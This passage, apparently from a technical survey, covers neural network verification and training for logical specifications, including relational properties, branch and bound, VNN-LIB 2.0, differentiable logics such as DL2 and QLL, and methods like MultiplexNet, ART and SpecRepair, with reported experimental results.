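Global robustness applies the ε-ball requirement to pairs of inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines it over a box of inputs, where any two inputs within ε of each other must have outputs within a chosen distance δ. A verifier can check this on a joint network that runs two copies of the original side by side and subtracts their outputs in a final layer. The joint network takes both inputs as one long vector, and the precondition constrains each coordinate of the first input relative to its counterpart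 in the second. For an MNIST image, this gives 784 bands like the one above, and covering each band with ten boxes would take 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes in the joint input space.

Changing variables to x and x′ − x turns the precondition that x and x′ are close into a box, but plain interval propagation still does not track how the two copies of the network are related. For f(x) = x and inputs in [0, 1], each copy has outputs in [0, 1], so the difference between the outputs gets the interval [−1, 1], however close the inputs are.

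A better method carries an extra interval for each neuron that bounds the difference between its values in the two copies. In an affine layer, the biases cancel, so the weights alone map input differences to output differences. In a ReLU layer, the difference between two outputs always lies between 0 and the difference between the two inputs. For f(x) = x and inputs within 0.1 of each other, this method gives the exact answer, [−0.1, 0.1]. For |x| written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it gives [−0.2, 0.2], which is twice as wide as the true range because of the dependency problem.

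Gradients can sometimes replace the second run. The interval bounds on gradients described earlier can prove monotonicity, and an upper limit on the size of the derivative gives a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. But gradients cannot replace the second run when a constraint relates an image to its blurred version, or a network to its compressed copy.

Exact verification of requirements that compare two runs of a network isn't fundamentally harder than exact verification of robustness. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), this holds for monotonicity and for the fairness requirement that a decision must not change when only a protected attribute such as gender changes. A few extra threshold nodes can turn either one into a question about one input box and one output interval. The paper stresses that these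 remain different requirements and share only their computational difficulty. The result also covers only exact verification, so it does not show that interval bounds on the joint network will be tight enough to prove anything.

### For every input, there exists

All the requirements so far begin with "for every input". Some add a "there exists" inside: for every state of a vehicle, there exists an action that keeps it safe. Suppose f(x, u) measures the safety of action u in state x, and the requirement is

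for every x, there exists a u with f(x, u) ≥ 0

Propagating a box of states and actions gives a lower and an upper bound on f. A lower bound of at least 0 would prove that every action is safe, which is more than the requirement demands. A positive upper bound proves nothing, because f may never reach it. For example, |x| − 1.5 is at most −0.5 for x in [−1, 1], but its interval upper bound is 0.5 when |x| is written as two ReLUs. An outer bound can show that something never happens, but showing that it does happen requires a witness, which here is an action that works.

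One fixed action may work for a whole box of states, and if none does, splitting the box can help. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and each state needs an action u in [−1, 1] that brings x + u between −0.5 and 0.5. No single u works for all states, because x + u then covers a range of width 2, while the target range has width 1. If the box is split at 0, u = 0.5 works for the left half and u = −0.5 works for the right, and interval bounds are enough to prove both.

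A controller network π can also supply the witness by choosing the action, so the requirement becomes "for every x, f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0", with no "there exists". The competition benchmark *cersyve*, described by Ladner and colleagues, does this for safety certificates of control systems by building the control policy and the system's dynamics into the network. A proof may then fail because the controller chose badly, even though a safe action exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* lists alternating quantifiers ("for every" followed by "there exists") among the few cases that do not reduce to ordinary interval verification.

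### What branch and bound restores

Splitting largely solves these problems for quantifier-free formulas over a box. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN handles each clause of the conjunctive normal form separately. A sub-box passes as soon as the bounds prove one alternative of the clause, and the verifier halves every sub-box that does not pass. The simplest rule halves the longest side. A usually better rule halves the side along the coordinate i with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where aᵢ is the coordinate's coefficient in CROWN's linear lower bound and uᵢ − lᵢ is the side's width. Different sub-boxes can pass on different alternatives, which a single interval pass does not allow.

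The number of sub-boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. One example is the earlier requirement "y ≤ 0.1 or y ≥ −0.1", where y is now the sum of d inputs, each in [−1, 1]. A sub-box passes only if y is at least −0.1 throughout it or at most 0.1 throughout it, so it can cover only a small piece of the surface where y = 0. Dividing the size of the surface by the largest piece one box can cover gives a minimum of 20 boxes for two inputs, 600 for three and 2.3 million for five. Even exact bounds on each atom would not reduce these numbers.

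The verifier needs only two cases to prove the same requirement if it splits on y, into y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0. It can also prove the requirement without any split by using the equally weighted average of the atoms. So the growth depends heavily on what the verifier splits and how it combines the alternatives.

One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with up to 100 variables, as ReLU networks. Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding tool, solved all of them within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. Trying every assignment of 100 variables would be infeasible, so good splitting can avoid the worst case on random problems of this size.

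A second benchmark checks Lyapunov conditions for a quadrotor controller with six inputs and a network of 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs, while no other tool proved any. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which may have favoured its tool. Still, the result suggests that proving such formulas depends on good splitting even for a tiny network.

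Splitting is harder to use in training than in verification, because a verifier splits a problem once for fixed weights, while training changes the weights at every step. Using 100 sub-boxes per example would multiply the computation of every interval pass by 100. This can be practical for systems with few inputs. CT-BaB, which uses branch and bound during certified training, produced the quadrotor controller and its Lyapunov function. Images have too many inputs for fine splitting.

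### What VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users state

Most verifiers in the competition read requirements in a language called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output, each of which can be a vector or a larger array. Other requirements needed workarounds. One benchmark compares a controller's output with a linear function of its input, so connections were added to copy the inputs to the output layer. Another group, working on power grids, built the sines and cosines of their requirement into the network. To compare two runs of a network, users merged two copies of it into one file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that a solver then cannot share bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is not the one that people deploy.

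Version 2.0 removes many of these restrictions. A query can declare several networks, give each of them several inputs and outputs, and name values in hidden layers. Its inequalities can add, subtract and multiply any of these quantities. The keyword "equal-to" marks a declaration as another run of the same network, and "isomorphic-to" marks a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a version after retraining. A user can state that a network f's score must not fall when its first input rises by declaring f and a copy of f. The query requires that the copy's first input is at least as large as f's, that all other inputs are equal, and that the copy's score is lower. If no pair of inputs satisfies all three conditions, f is monotonic in its first input.

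As this example shows, a query describes a counterexample. The solver looks for inputs that make every assertion true, and the requirement holds if there are none. Negating the requirement to get the query swaps "and" and "or". Robustness is a conjunction, so its query is the disjunction "class 1 wins, or class 2 wins, and so on". ACAS Xu property 2 is a disjunction, so its query is the conjunction "clear of conflict scores at least as high as each rival". To check whether a requirement suits intervals, a user can therefore look for an "and" between output conditions in the query. The language has no "not", so users have to push negations down to the atoms by hand.

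Assertions cannot contain quantifiers. A query has only one implicit quantifier, a "there exists" over all the inputs together, so the requirement it tests has only one "for all". Monotonicity and comparisons between networks fit this form, but "for every state, there exists a safe action" does not, unless a controller supplies the action.

Solvers have started to support VNN-LIB 2.0. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format. In the extended track, four of the six benchmarks existed only in that format, including one on monotonic and one on isomorphic ACAS Xu networks. Only six of the 13 tools appear in the extended track's ranking. α,β-CROWN had the best result on all six benchmarks. PyRAT, in third place, handles several runs with zonotopes that track the relations between inputs and networks that separate intervals discard.

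## Training methods for general logical formulas

A verifier that splits a problem into cases can check many formulas that a single interval pass cannot prove. But it can only prove a formula that the network satisfies, and training on data alone often does not produce such a network. Gradient descent works by minimising a number, so training towards a formula requires translating it into a loss. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for this translation. The rules can translate almost any formula, but a low loss does not prove that the network satisfies it. Other methods provide guarantees by building the formula into the output layer, splitting the input region during training, or repairing a network until a verifier accepts it.

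### From a formula to a loss

DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics"), which Fischer, Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, was one of the first logics designed for this purpose. Its loss is 0 when a formula is true and positive otherwise. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, give these rules:

| Formula | DL2 loss |
|---|---|
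| x ≤ y | max(x − y, 0) |
| x ≠ y | a positive constant if x = y, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |
| not (x ≤ y) | loss of "y ≤ x and x ≠ y" |
| if A then B | loss of "(not A) or B" |

Losses are never negative, so a sum (used for "and") is 0 only if both parts are 0, while a product (used for "or") is 0 if either factor is 0. For the drone requirement 0.184 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.19, an output of 0.192 breaks only the upper limit, so its loss is 0 + 0.002. An overview table that Flinkow and colleagues published in 2025 swaps the rules for "and" and "or" by mistake.

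The size of a positive loss is harder to interpret. If a network violates A and B by 3 each, the loss is 6 for "A and B" but 9 for "A or B", even though "A or B" is the weaker requirement. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticise DL2 for this in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. This matters because training rarely reaches a loss of exactly 0 on all the data, so a smaller loss should mean that the network is closer to satisfying the formula.

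Fuzzy logics are much older. They give every formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training minimises 1 minus that degree. They differ in their rules for the connectives. Here are three of them, applied to an A with truth 0.6 and a B with truth 0.9:

| Logic | A and B | Example | A or B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.6 | max(a, b) | 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.5 | min(1, a + b) | 1 |
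| Product | ab | 0.54 | a + b − ab | 0.96 |

Gödel's rules are the minimum and maximum used in the previous section to compile a formula into one number. Łukasiewicz's "or" can count a disjunction as fully true even when neither alternative is fully true.

Fuzzy logics also need a degree of truth for each inequality. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan use

truth of "x ≤ y" = 1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y| + 0.05)

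which measures the violation relative to the size of the numbers. Both "21 ≤ 20" and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" get a truth of about 0.976, whereas DL2 gives them losses of 1 and 1,000.

### Searching for violations

These rules give the loss at one input, but a requirement has to hold for every input in a region. DL2 has no "for all" in its language. As Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, it handles the quantifier separately, by searching for a bad input. The training objective is

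prediction loss at x + λ · max { logical loss at x′ : x′ in the box }

where λ sets the weight of the formula. PGD estimates the maximum. This is adversarial training with a different inner loss, so the search may again miss the worst input.

The weight λ is difficult to choose. In their 2023 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues repeated the training with 15 values of λ between 0 and 10 for each combination of logic and dataset. They warn that if λ is poorly chosen, a logic that should do badly can outperform one that should do well. Later methods adjust λ automatically during training by comparing the gradients of the two losses.

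Replacing the search with interval bounds would make the estimate sound, since sums, products and maxima all have interval rules. But it would not help with disjunctions. For "y ≤ 0.1 or y ≥ −0.1", which is true for every y, the DL2 loss is

max(y − 0.1, 0) · max(−0.1 − y, 0)

At least one factor is always 0, so the loss is 0 everywhere. But if y lies in [−1, 1], each factor has the interval [0, 0.9], and the upper bound on the product is 0.81. That bound can reach 0 only if one factor is 0 throughout the box, so one alternative must hold for every input. The earlier interval test was too strict because it required the same condition. For formulas that join "≤" atoms with "and" and "or", interval bounds on the DL2 loss prove the same cases as interval bounds on the minimum and maximum.

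The training signal does differ. If the two factors have upper bounds of 0.9 and 0.2, the derivative of the product is 0.2 with respect to the larger bound and 0.9 with respect to the smaller one. Gradient descent therefore mostly reduces the smaller bound, which belongs to the alternative that is already closer to holding everywhere.

### How well the formulas hold under attack

The 2023 comparison includes a requirement with an "or" in it, that a traffic sign classifier give each group of similar signs, such as speed limits, a total probability that is either very low or very high. The classifier trained on data alone met this requirement for 49.97% of the test images and had an accuracy of 89.93%. Training with DL2 increased the share to 77.25% but lowered accuracy to 88.16%. With Łukasiewicz's logic, the share was 78.43% and accuracy was 85.26%.

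The differences were larger for a requirement built from implications, such as that an image which might show a car should get a higher score for "truck" than for "dog". On CIFAR-10, DL2 raised satisfaction of the requirement only from 48.65% to 52.21%. The best fuzzy implication raised it to 90.74%, while accuracy fell from 79.06% to 78.31%. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that a poor value of λ explains much of DL2's result. Both experiments checked the formula only at the test images, without searching the inputs around them.

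The 2025 experiments added that search. On MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues required that no output change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3:

| Measure | Data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| Satisfied at random points | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| Satisfied under attack | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

The results for the network trained on data alone show that random testing reveals little. Networks trained with the two logics do about equally well under attack, but the fuzzy logic lowers accuracy by 13 points, compared with 2 for DL2.

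They also trained the glider drone's controller on four requirements. The table gives the controller's prediction error (root mean squared error) as a share of its output range. Without a logical loss, the error is 3.0%.

| Requirement | Under attack, data only | Under attack, DL2 | Error with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the path: output at least 0.187 | 34.38% | 98.44% | 5.5% |
| Near the path at a suitable angle: output from 0.184 to 0.19 | 0.00% | 95.31% | 8.6% |
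| Just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly: output at most 0.187 | 0.00% | 95.31% | 10.2% |
| Near the path: output changes at most 0.3 times as much as the input | 0.00% | 71.88% | 15.4% |

On the last requirement, a fuzzy logic reached 93.75%, with an error of 18.0%. The figures 93.75%, 95.31% and 98.44% are rounded multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test used only 64 situations. The gap between 98.44% and 95.31% would then be two situations.

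Each of these figures gives the share of cases in which PGD found no violation, so none of them proves that no violation exists. Flinkow and colleagues state that methods based on a logical loss give almost no formal guarantees.

### A no-go theorem

Minimum and maximum express "and" and "or" exactly, but they work badly for training. If a network violates two parts of a conjunction by 0.5 and 0.4, only the larger violation receives any gradient. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) asked for "shadow-lifting" connectives, in which any improvement in one part improves the whole. They proved that such a connective for "and" cannot be both idempotent ("A and A" has the same value as A) and associative (the grouping of a long conjunction does not matter).

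The proof takes only a few lines if shadow-lifting means that the connective f strictly increases in each argument. Associativity and idempotence give

f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b) = f(a, b)

Since f strictly increases in its second argument, equal results mean equal second arguments, so f(a, b) = b. But then f does not depend on a, which contradicts the assumption that it increases with a.

Every differentiable logic therefore lacks at least one desirable property. Minimum and maximum are not shadow-lifting. DL2's sum is not idempotent, because the loss for "A and A" is twice the loss for A. Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic, called STL after the Signal Temporal Logic for which they designed it, is not associative. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) formalises DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics in the proof assistant Rocq.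 In the process, it corrects errors in the literature, including gaps in proofs about shadow-lifting.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a logic, QLL, that gives up idempotence but keeps the error small. Its loss can be any real number. Zero or less means true, and a more negative value means true by a wider margin. If a and b are the losses of A and B, the rules are:

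| Formula | QLL loss |
|---|---|
| x ≤ y | x − y |
| not A | −a |
| A and B | (1/p) · ln(exp(pa) + exp(pb)) |
| A or B | −(1/p) · ln(exp(−pa) + exp(−pb)) |
| if A then B | b − a |

As the "hardness" p grows, the loss for "and" approaches the maximum of the two losses, and the loss for "or" approaches the minimum. At p = 5, the conjunction of violations of 0.5 and 0.4 has a loss of about 0.59, and the larger violation receives 62% of the gradient and the smaller one 38%. The loss for "A and A" is (ln 2)/p higher than the loss for A, which is a difference of about 0.14 at p = 5.

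The rule for "if A then B" differs from the rule for "(not A) or B". Applied to "every cat is an animal", it gives z_cat − z_animal, so the requirement becomes z_animal ≥ z_cat. This inequality is the single atom that replaced the disjunction in the previous section, and it still forbids some harmless outputs.

When the hardness p is finite, the rule for "or" slightly underestimates the loss. If the network violates both alternatives by 0.1 and p = 5, the loss is 0.1 − 0.14 = −0.04, so the formula counts as true. The error is at most (ln k)/p for k alternatives, but checks of a trained network should use the exact minimum and maximum. Interval bounds are still loose. For "y ≤ 0.1 or y ≥ −0.1" with y in [−1, 1] and p = 5, the highest loss is −0.24, but the interval upper bound is 0.76.

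Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) present the theory behind QLL in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*. They object that DL2's guarantee applies only when the loss is exactly 0. In their calculus, proofs have degrees of validity, and they show that a formula with loss s is provable to degree exp(−s). Every value of the loss therefore has a logical meaning, and reducing it increases the degree to which the network satisfies the formula. But the theorem concerns one input at a time. The theory does not cover the quantifier "for every image in the ε-ball", so a network trained with QLL still needs a verifier.

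### Verified results

Flinkow and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with each logic, using PGD to find violations, and then ran the complete verifier Marabou on a sample of test cases with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The table shows the percentage of cases that Marabou proved, as the mean and standard deviation over five training runs. Where they tried several hardness settings for QLL or STL, it shows the best result.

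| Requirement | ε | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: the correct class has the highest logit | 0.2 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST: no confusion between clothing and footwear | 0.1 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 97.4 ± 2.5 |
| MNIST: the correct logit is at least 0.7 | 0.1 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
| Dice: never two opposite faces | 4/255 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 82.4 ± 18.9 | 82.9 ± 7.2 |
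| Dice: exactly one of each pair of opposite faces | 4/255 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags. The requirement for this dataset allows the network to mistake a shirt for a coat but not for a boot. The dice classifier has to recognise the three visible faces of a die in a photograph.

The results vary widely between runs. Scores can't be negative, so DL2's 10.4 ± 21.6 is possible only if one of the five runs reached at least 46% and the other four averaged less than 2%. DL2's best run was about as good as QLL's average. The Fashion-MNIST result is more convincing, although it depends on the hardness. At p = 5, QLL proved 87.2 ± 12.3%. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 84.4% with QLL at its best setting and 86.9% with DL2.

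Part of QLL's lead comes from how its loss treats a single inequality rather than from its connectives. The requirement that the correct logit be at least 0.7 contains no "and" or "or", yet STL and QLL still beat DL2 on it by 69 points. Their losses keep falling after the network meets the requirement, so training pushes the logit further above 0.7, whereas DL2's loss stops at 0. QLL also beats STL by a wide margin on the first two requirements, so its connectives probably matter as well.

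The flat region at 0 also makes attacks unreliable. When PGD starts from a point where the DL2 formula holds, the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same networks twice, once with the loss used in training and once with the QLL loss:

| Requirement and training | Satisfied under attack, own loss | Satisfied under attack, QLL loss | Proved |
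|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST highest logit, Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MNIST highest logit, DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% |
| MNIST highest logit, QLL (p = 5) | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% |
| Clothing and footwear, DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% |
| Clothing and footwear, QLL (p = 1) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.4% |

The network trained with Gödel's logic looks almost perfectly robust when the attack uses its training loss, but it has almost no robustness under the other attack. The earlier results for DL2 and fuzzy logics under attack, including the drone results, may therefore be far too high if those attacks also used the training loss.

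Both of QLL's most striking results are for conjunctions of linear inequalities, which interval training can handle directly, but the experiments did not include interval training. On MNIST, the small convolutional network that Jovanović and colleagues trained with IBP reached 86.8% certified accuracy at the larger radius of 0.3. The networks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it gives no reason to prefer a logical loss for plain robustness.

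Disjunctions are the main test, and the results on them are mixed. QLL did well on "never two opposite faces", which a network can satisfy by recognising neither face of a pair. Requiring exactly one face of each pair rules that out, and the proved share drops to 14.7%. For a labelled photograph, an engineer could avoid the "or", because the visible face of each pair is known from the label. The requirement then becomes a conjunction of a positive score for each visible face and a negative score for each hidden face.

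Running these tests with Marabou took almost nine days, more than twice as long as all the training. Flinkow and colleagues deliberately used small networks and describe the experiments as demonstrations that do not reflect real applications.

### Satisfying a formula by a shortcut

A network can satisfy "if P then Q" by making P false everywhere. Li and colleagues show this with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all sixes in the MNIST training set and added the rule that if the image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6. The network trained with DL2 satisfied the rule for 91.3% of the sixes in the test set, but always by not recognising the rotated image as a 9, and it never predicted a 6.

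On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the same shortcut let DL2 satisfy the rule in 98.8% of cases but reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 69.9%.

Their remedy gives each part of the formula a weight that the training process learns. If S₁ and S₂ are the violations of two alternatives, the loss of the disjunction is

min over τ of τ · S₁ + (1 − τ) · S₂, with τ between 0 and 1

A conjunction has the same form as a disjunction, but with a maximum in place of the minimum. Once the weights on the two parts converge, the loss equals the smaller violation for "or" and the larger one for "and". Until then, both parts receive a gradient, so training can move toward whichever alternative fits the rest of the data. Li and colleagues also replace the fixed weight λ with a statistical model of how well the network satisfies the formula, so λ needs no tuning.

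With this method, the MNIST network recognised 97.7% of the sixes and its overall accuracy rose from 89.4% to 98.8%. On USPS the method reached 80.2%, close to the 82.1% of a network trained with all the labels. These figures are again measurements on test images. Interval bounds would not prevent the shortcut, because a network that makes P false throughout a box passes the interval test for "(not P) or Q".

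### Building the formula into the output

Some methods build the network so that its outputs satisfy the formula whatever its weights are. MultiplexNet, by Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), takes a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of linear inequalities on the outputs. For each alternative, it adds a transformation that maps any number the network produces to a value that satisfies that alternative.

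For the formula "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2", two suitable transformations of an unrestricted output v are

2 + softplus(v) and −2 − softplus(v)

because softplus is never negative. If v = 1, they give 3.31 and −3.31. The network also produces a probability for each alternative. During training, each candidate's error counts in proportion to its probability. If the target is 3, the squared errors are 0.10 and 39.9, so gradient descent raises the probability of the first alternative. In use, the network returns the more probable candidate, which satisfies the formula for every possible input.

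An ordinary ReLU network could not do this, however it was trained, because it is a continuous function. If it returned 3 for one input and −3 for another, it would return 0 somewhere between them. MultiplexNet can use both alternatives because its output jumps when the more probable alternative changes. Requiring interval bounds to prove a single alternative for each box has no disadvantage here, since a continuous network that satisfies this formula on a whole box has to use the same alternative throughout. The strict interval test is a disadvantage only when the alternatives overlap, as in "y ≤ 0.1 or y ≥ −0.1", or involve several outputs.

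Because of this jump, a tiny change in the input can move the output from 2 to −2, so MultiplexNet guarantees the formula but not robustness. The computation it needs grows with the number of alternatives, and a conjunction of ten clauses with two options each can expand to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Li and colleagues add that the method suits only alternatives that exclude each other, because it has to select exactly one. The guarantee still holds when alternatives overlap, because satisfying one of them is enough, but the selector then has more than one correct choice. Flinkow and colleagues list more recent output layers, including the Disjunctive Refinement Layer and the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer, both of which guarantee formulas whose permitted outputs do not form a convex set.

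### Correcting the order of the classes

MultiplexNet applies the same formula to every input, but collision avoidance needs rules that depend on the situation, such as "if the intruder is distant and slow, 'clear of conflict' must not have the worst score". *Self-Correcting Neural Networks for Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) enforces such rules with an extra layer after the network. The layer checks which preconditions the input meets, collects the corresponding postconditions, and reorders the scores if they violate any of those postconditions.

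Suppose "clear of conflict" has a score of 5, "strong right" has 4, and the other three advisories have lower scores. The highest score is the worst, so this breaks the rule. Swapping the 5 and the 4 fixes the violation, and the aircraft still follows the same advisory, the one with the lowest score. In general, the layer keeps the network's original choice whenever the rules allow it.

A postcondition may join comparisons between scores with "and" and "or". Disjunctions cause no difficulty because the layer processes one concrete input at a time and never has to bound a whole region. The layer works for networks of any size and adds less than a millisecond per run. However, it can only rearrange scores, so it can enforce property 2 of ACAS Xu but not property 1, which limits a score to 1,500. If the rules for an input contradict each other, no order satisfies them and the layer reports a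 failure.

When the rules forbid the network's original output, the layer chooses a replacement using only the rules and the network's scores, so the replacement may still be a poor flying decision. The layer also cannot make an image classifier robust on new images, because its rules must specify in advance which class is required for which inputs.

### Splitting the input region during training

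Other methods leave the architecture alone and prove the formula for the finished weights. ART, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), stands for "abstraction refinement-guided training". It extends certified training to formulas that a single box cannot prove:

1. Divide the input region into boxes.
2. Compute a sound set of possible outputs for each box.
3. Define a loss that measures how far these sets reach into the forbidden outputs, and add it to the ordinary training loss.
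4. Update the weights, and split the boxes that contribute most to the loss.
5. Stop when the loss from step 3 is zero on every box.

A loss of zero proves that the network satisfies the formula, because the sets contain every output that the network can produce. For the earlier requirement "a ≥ 0 or b ≥ 0", with a = 1 − 4 · ReLU(x) and b = 1 − 4 · ReLU(−x), the loss on the whole box [−1, 1] is positive, so training would change weights that already satisfy the formula. If the box is split at 0, the loss is zero with the same weights.

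Lin and colleagues used ART to train provably correct networks for ACAS Xu properties, with little drop in accuracy. These networks have only five inputs, so the number of boxes stays manageable. But training is not guaranteed to bring the loss to zero, and a network is proven correct only if it does.

### Repair from counterexamples

An engineer who already has an accurate network may prefer to keep it and remove its violations. SpecRepair, a tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, searches for inputs that violate the formula, using the minimum and maximum form described earlier, and resumes training with a penalty on those counterexamples. It then runs a verifier, and if the verifier finds another violation, SpecRepair adds that input to the counterexamples and trains again. The repair is complete once the verifier proves the formula.

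The final proof covers the whole input region and is as reliable as the verifier. The penalty can handle disjunctions without special difficulty because it evaluates the formula at individual inputs, and the network can satisfy a different disjunct at each counterexample. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues applied the tool to ACAS Xu and to image classifiers and report that the repaired networks kept their accuracy.

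The loop may never end. Boetius and colleagues proved that it ends for some simpler models and constructed a general setting in which it does not. The question is still open for neural networks. Each round may also need an exact verification, which can take hours for a single ACAS Xu property. Unlike interval training, the repeated training does not make the proof easier.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the form of the requirement and on whether it needs a proof:

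| Method | Suitable requirements | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | Inequalities that must all hold, over one or more boxes | A proof for each box that a verifier certifies | Lower natural accuracy |
| DL2, fuzzy logics or QLL | Almost any formula without quantifiers, over a box | None until a verifier proves the formula | Tuning the loss; slow verification afterwards |
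| MultiplexNet | A short list of alternatives, each made of linear inequalities on the outputs | Every output satisfies the formula | One transformation per alternative; sudden jumps in the output |
| Self-correcting layer | Rules about the order of the scores that depend on the input | Every output satisfies the rules unless they conflict | A check at every run; some corrections may be poor choices |
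| ART | Formulas with "or" over a region with few inputs | A proof if the loss reaches zero | The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs |
| SpecRepair | An existing network and a formula that a verifier accepts | A proof if the loop ends | Repeated searches, training and verification |
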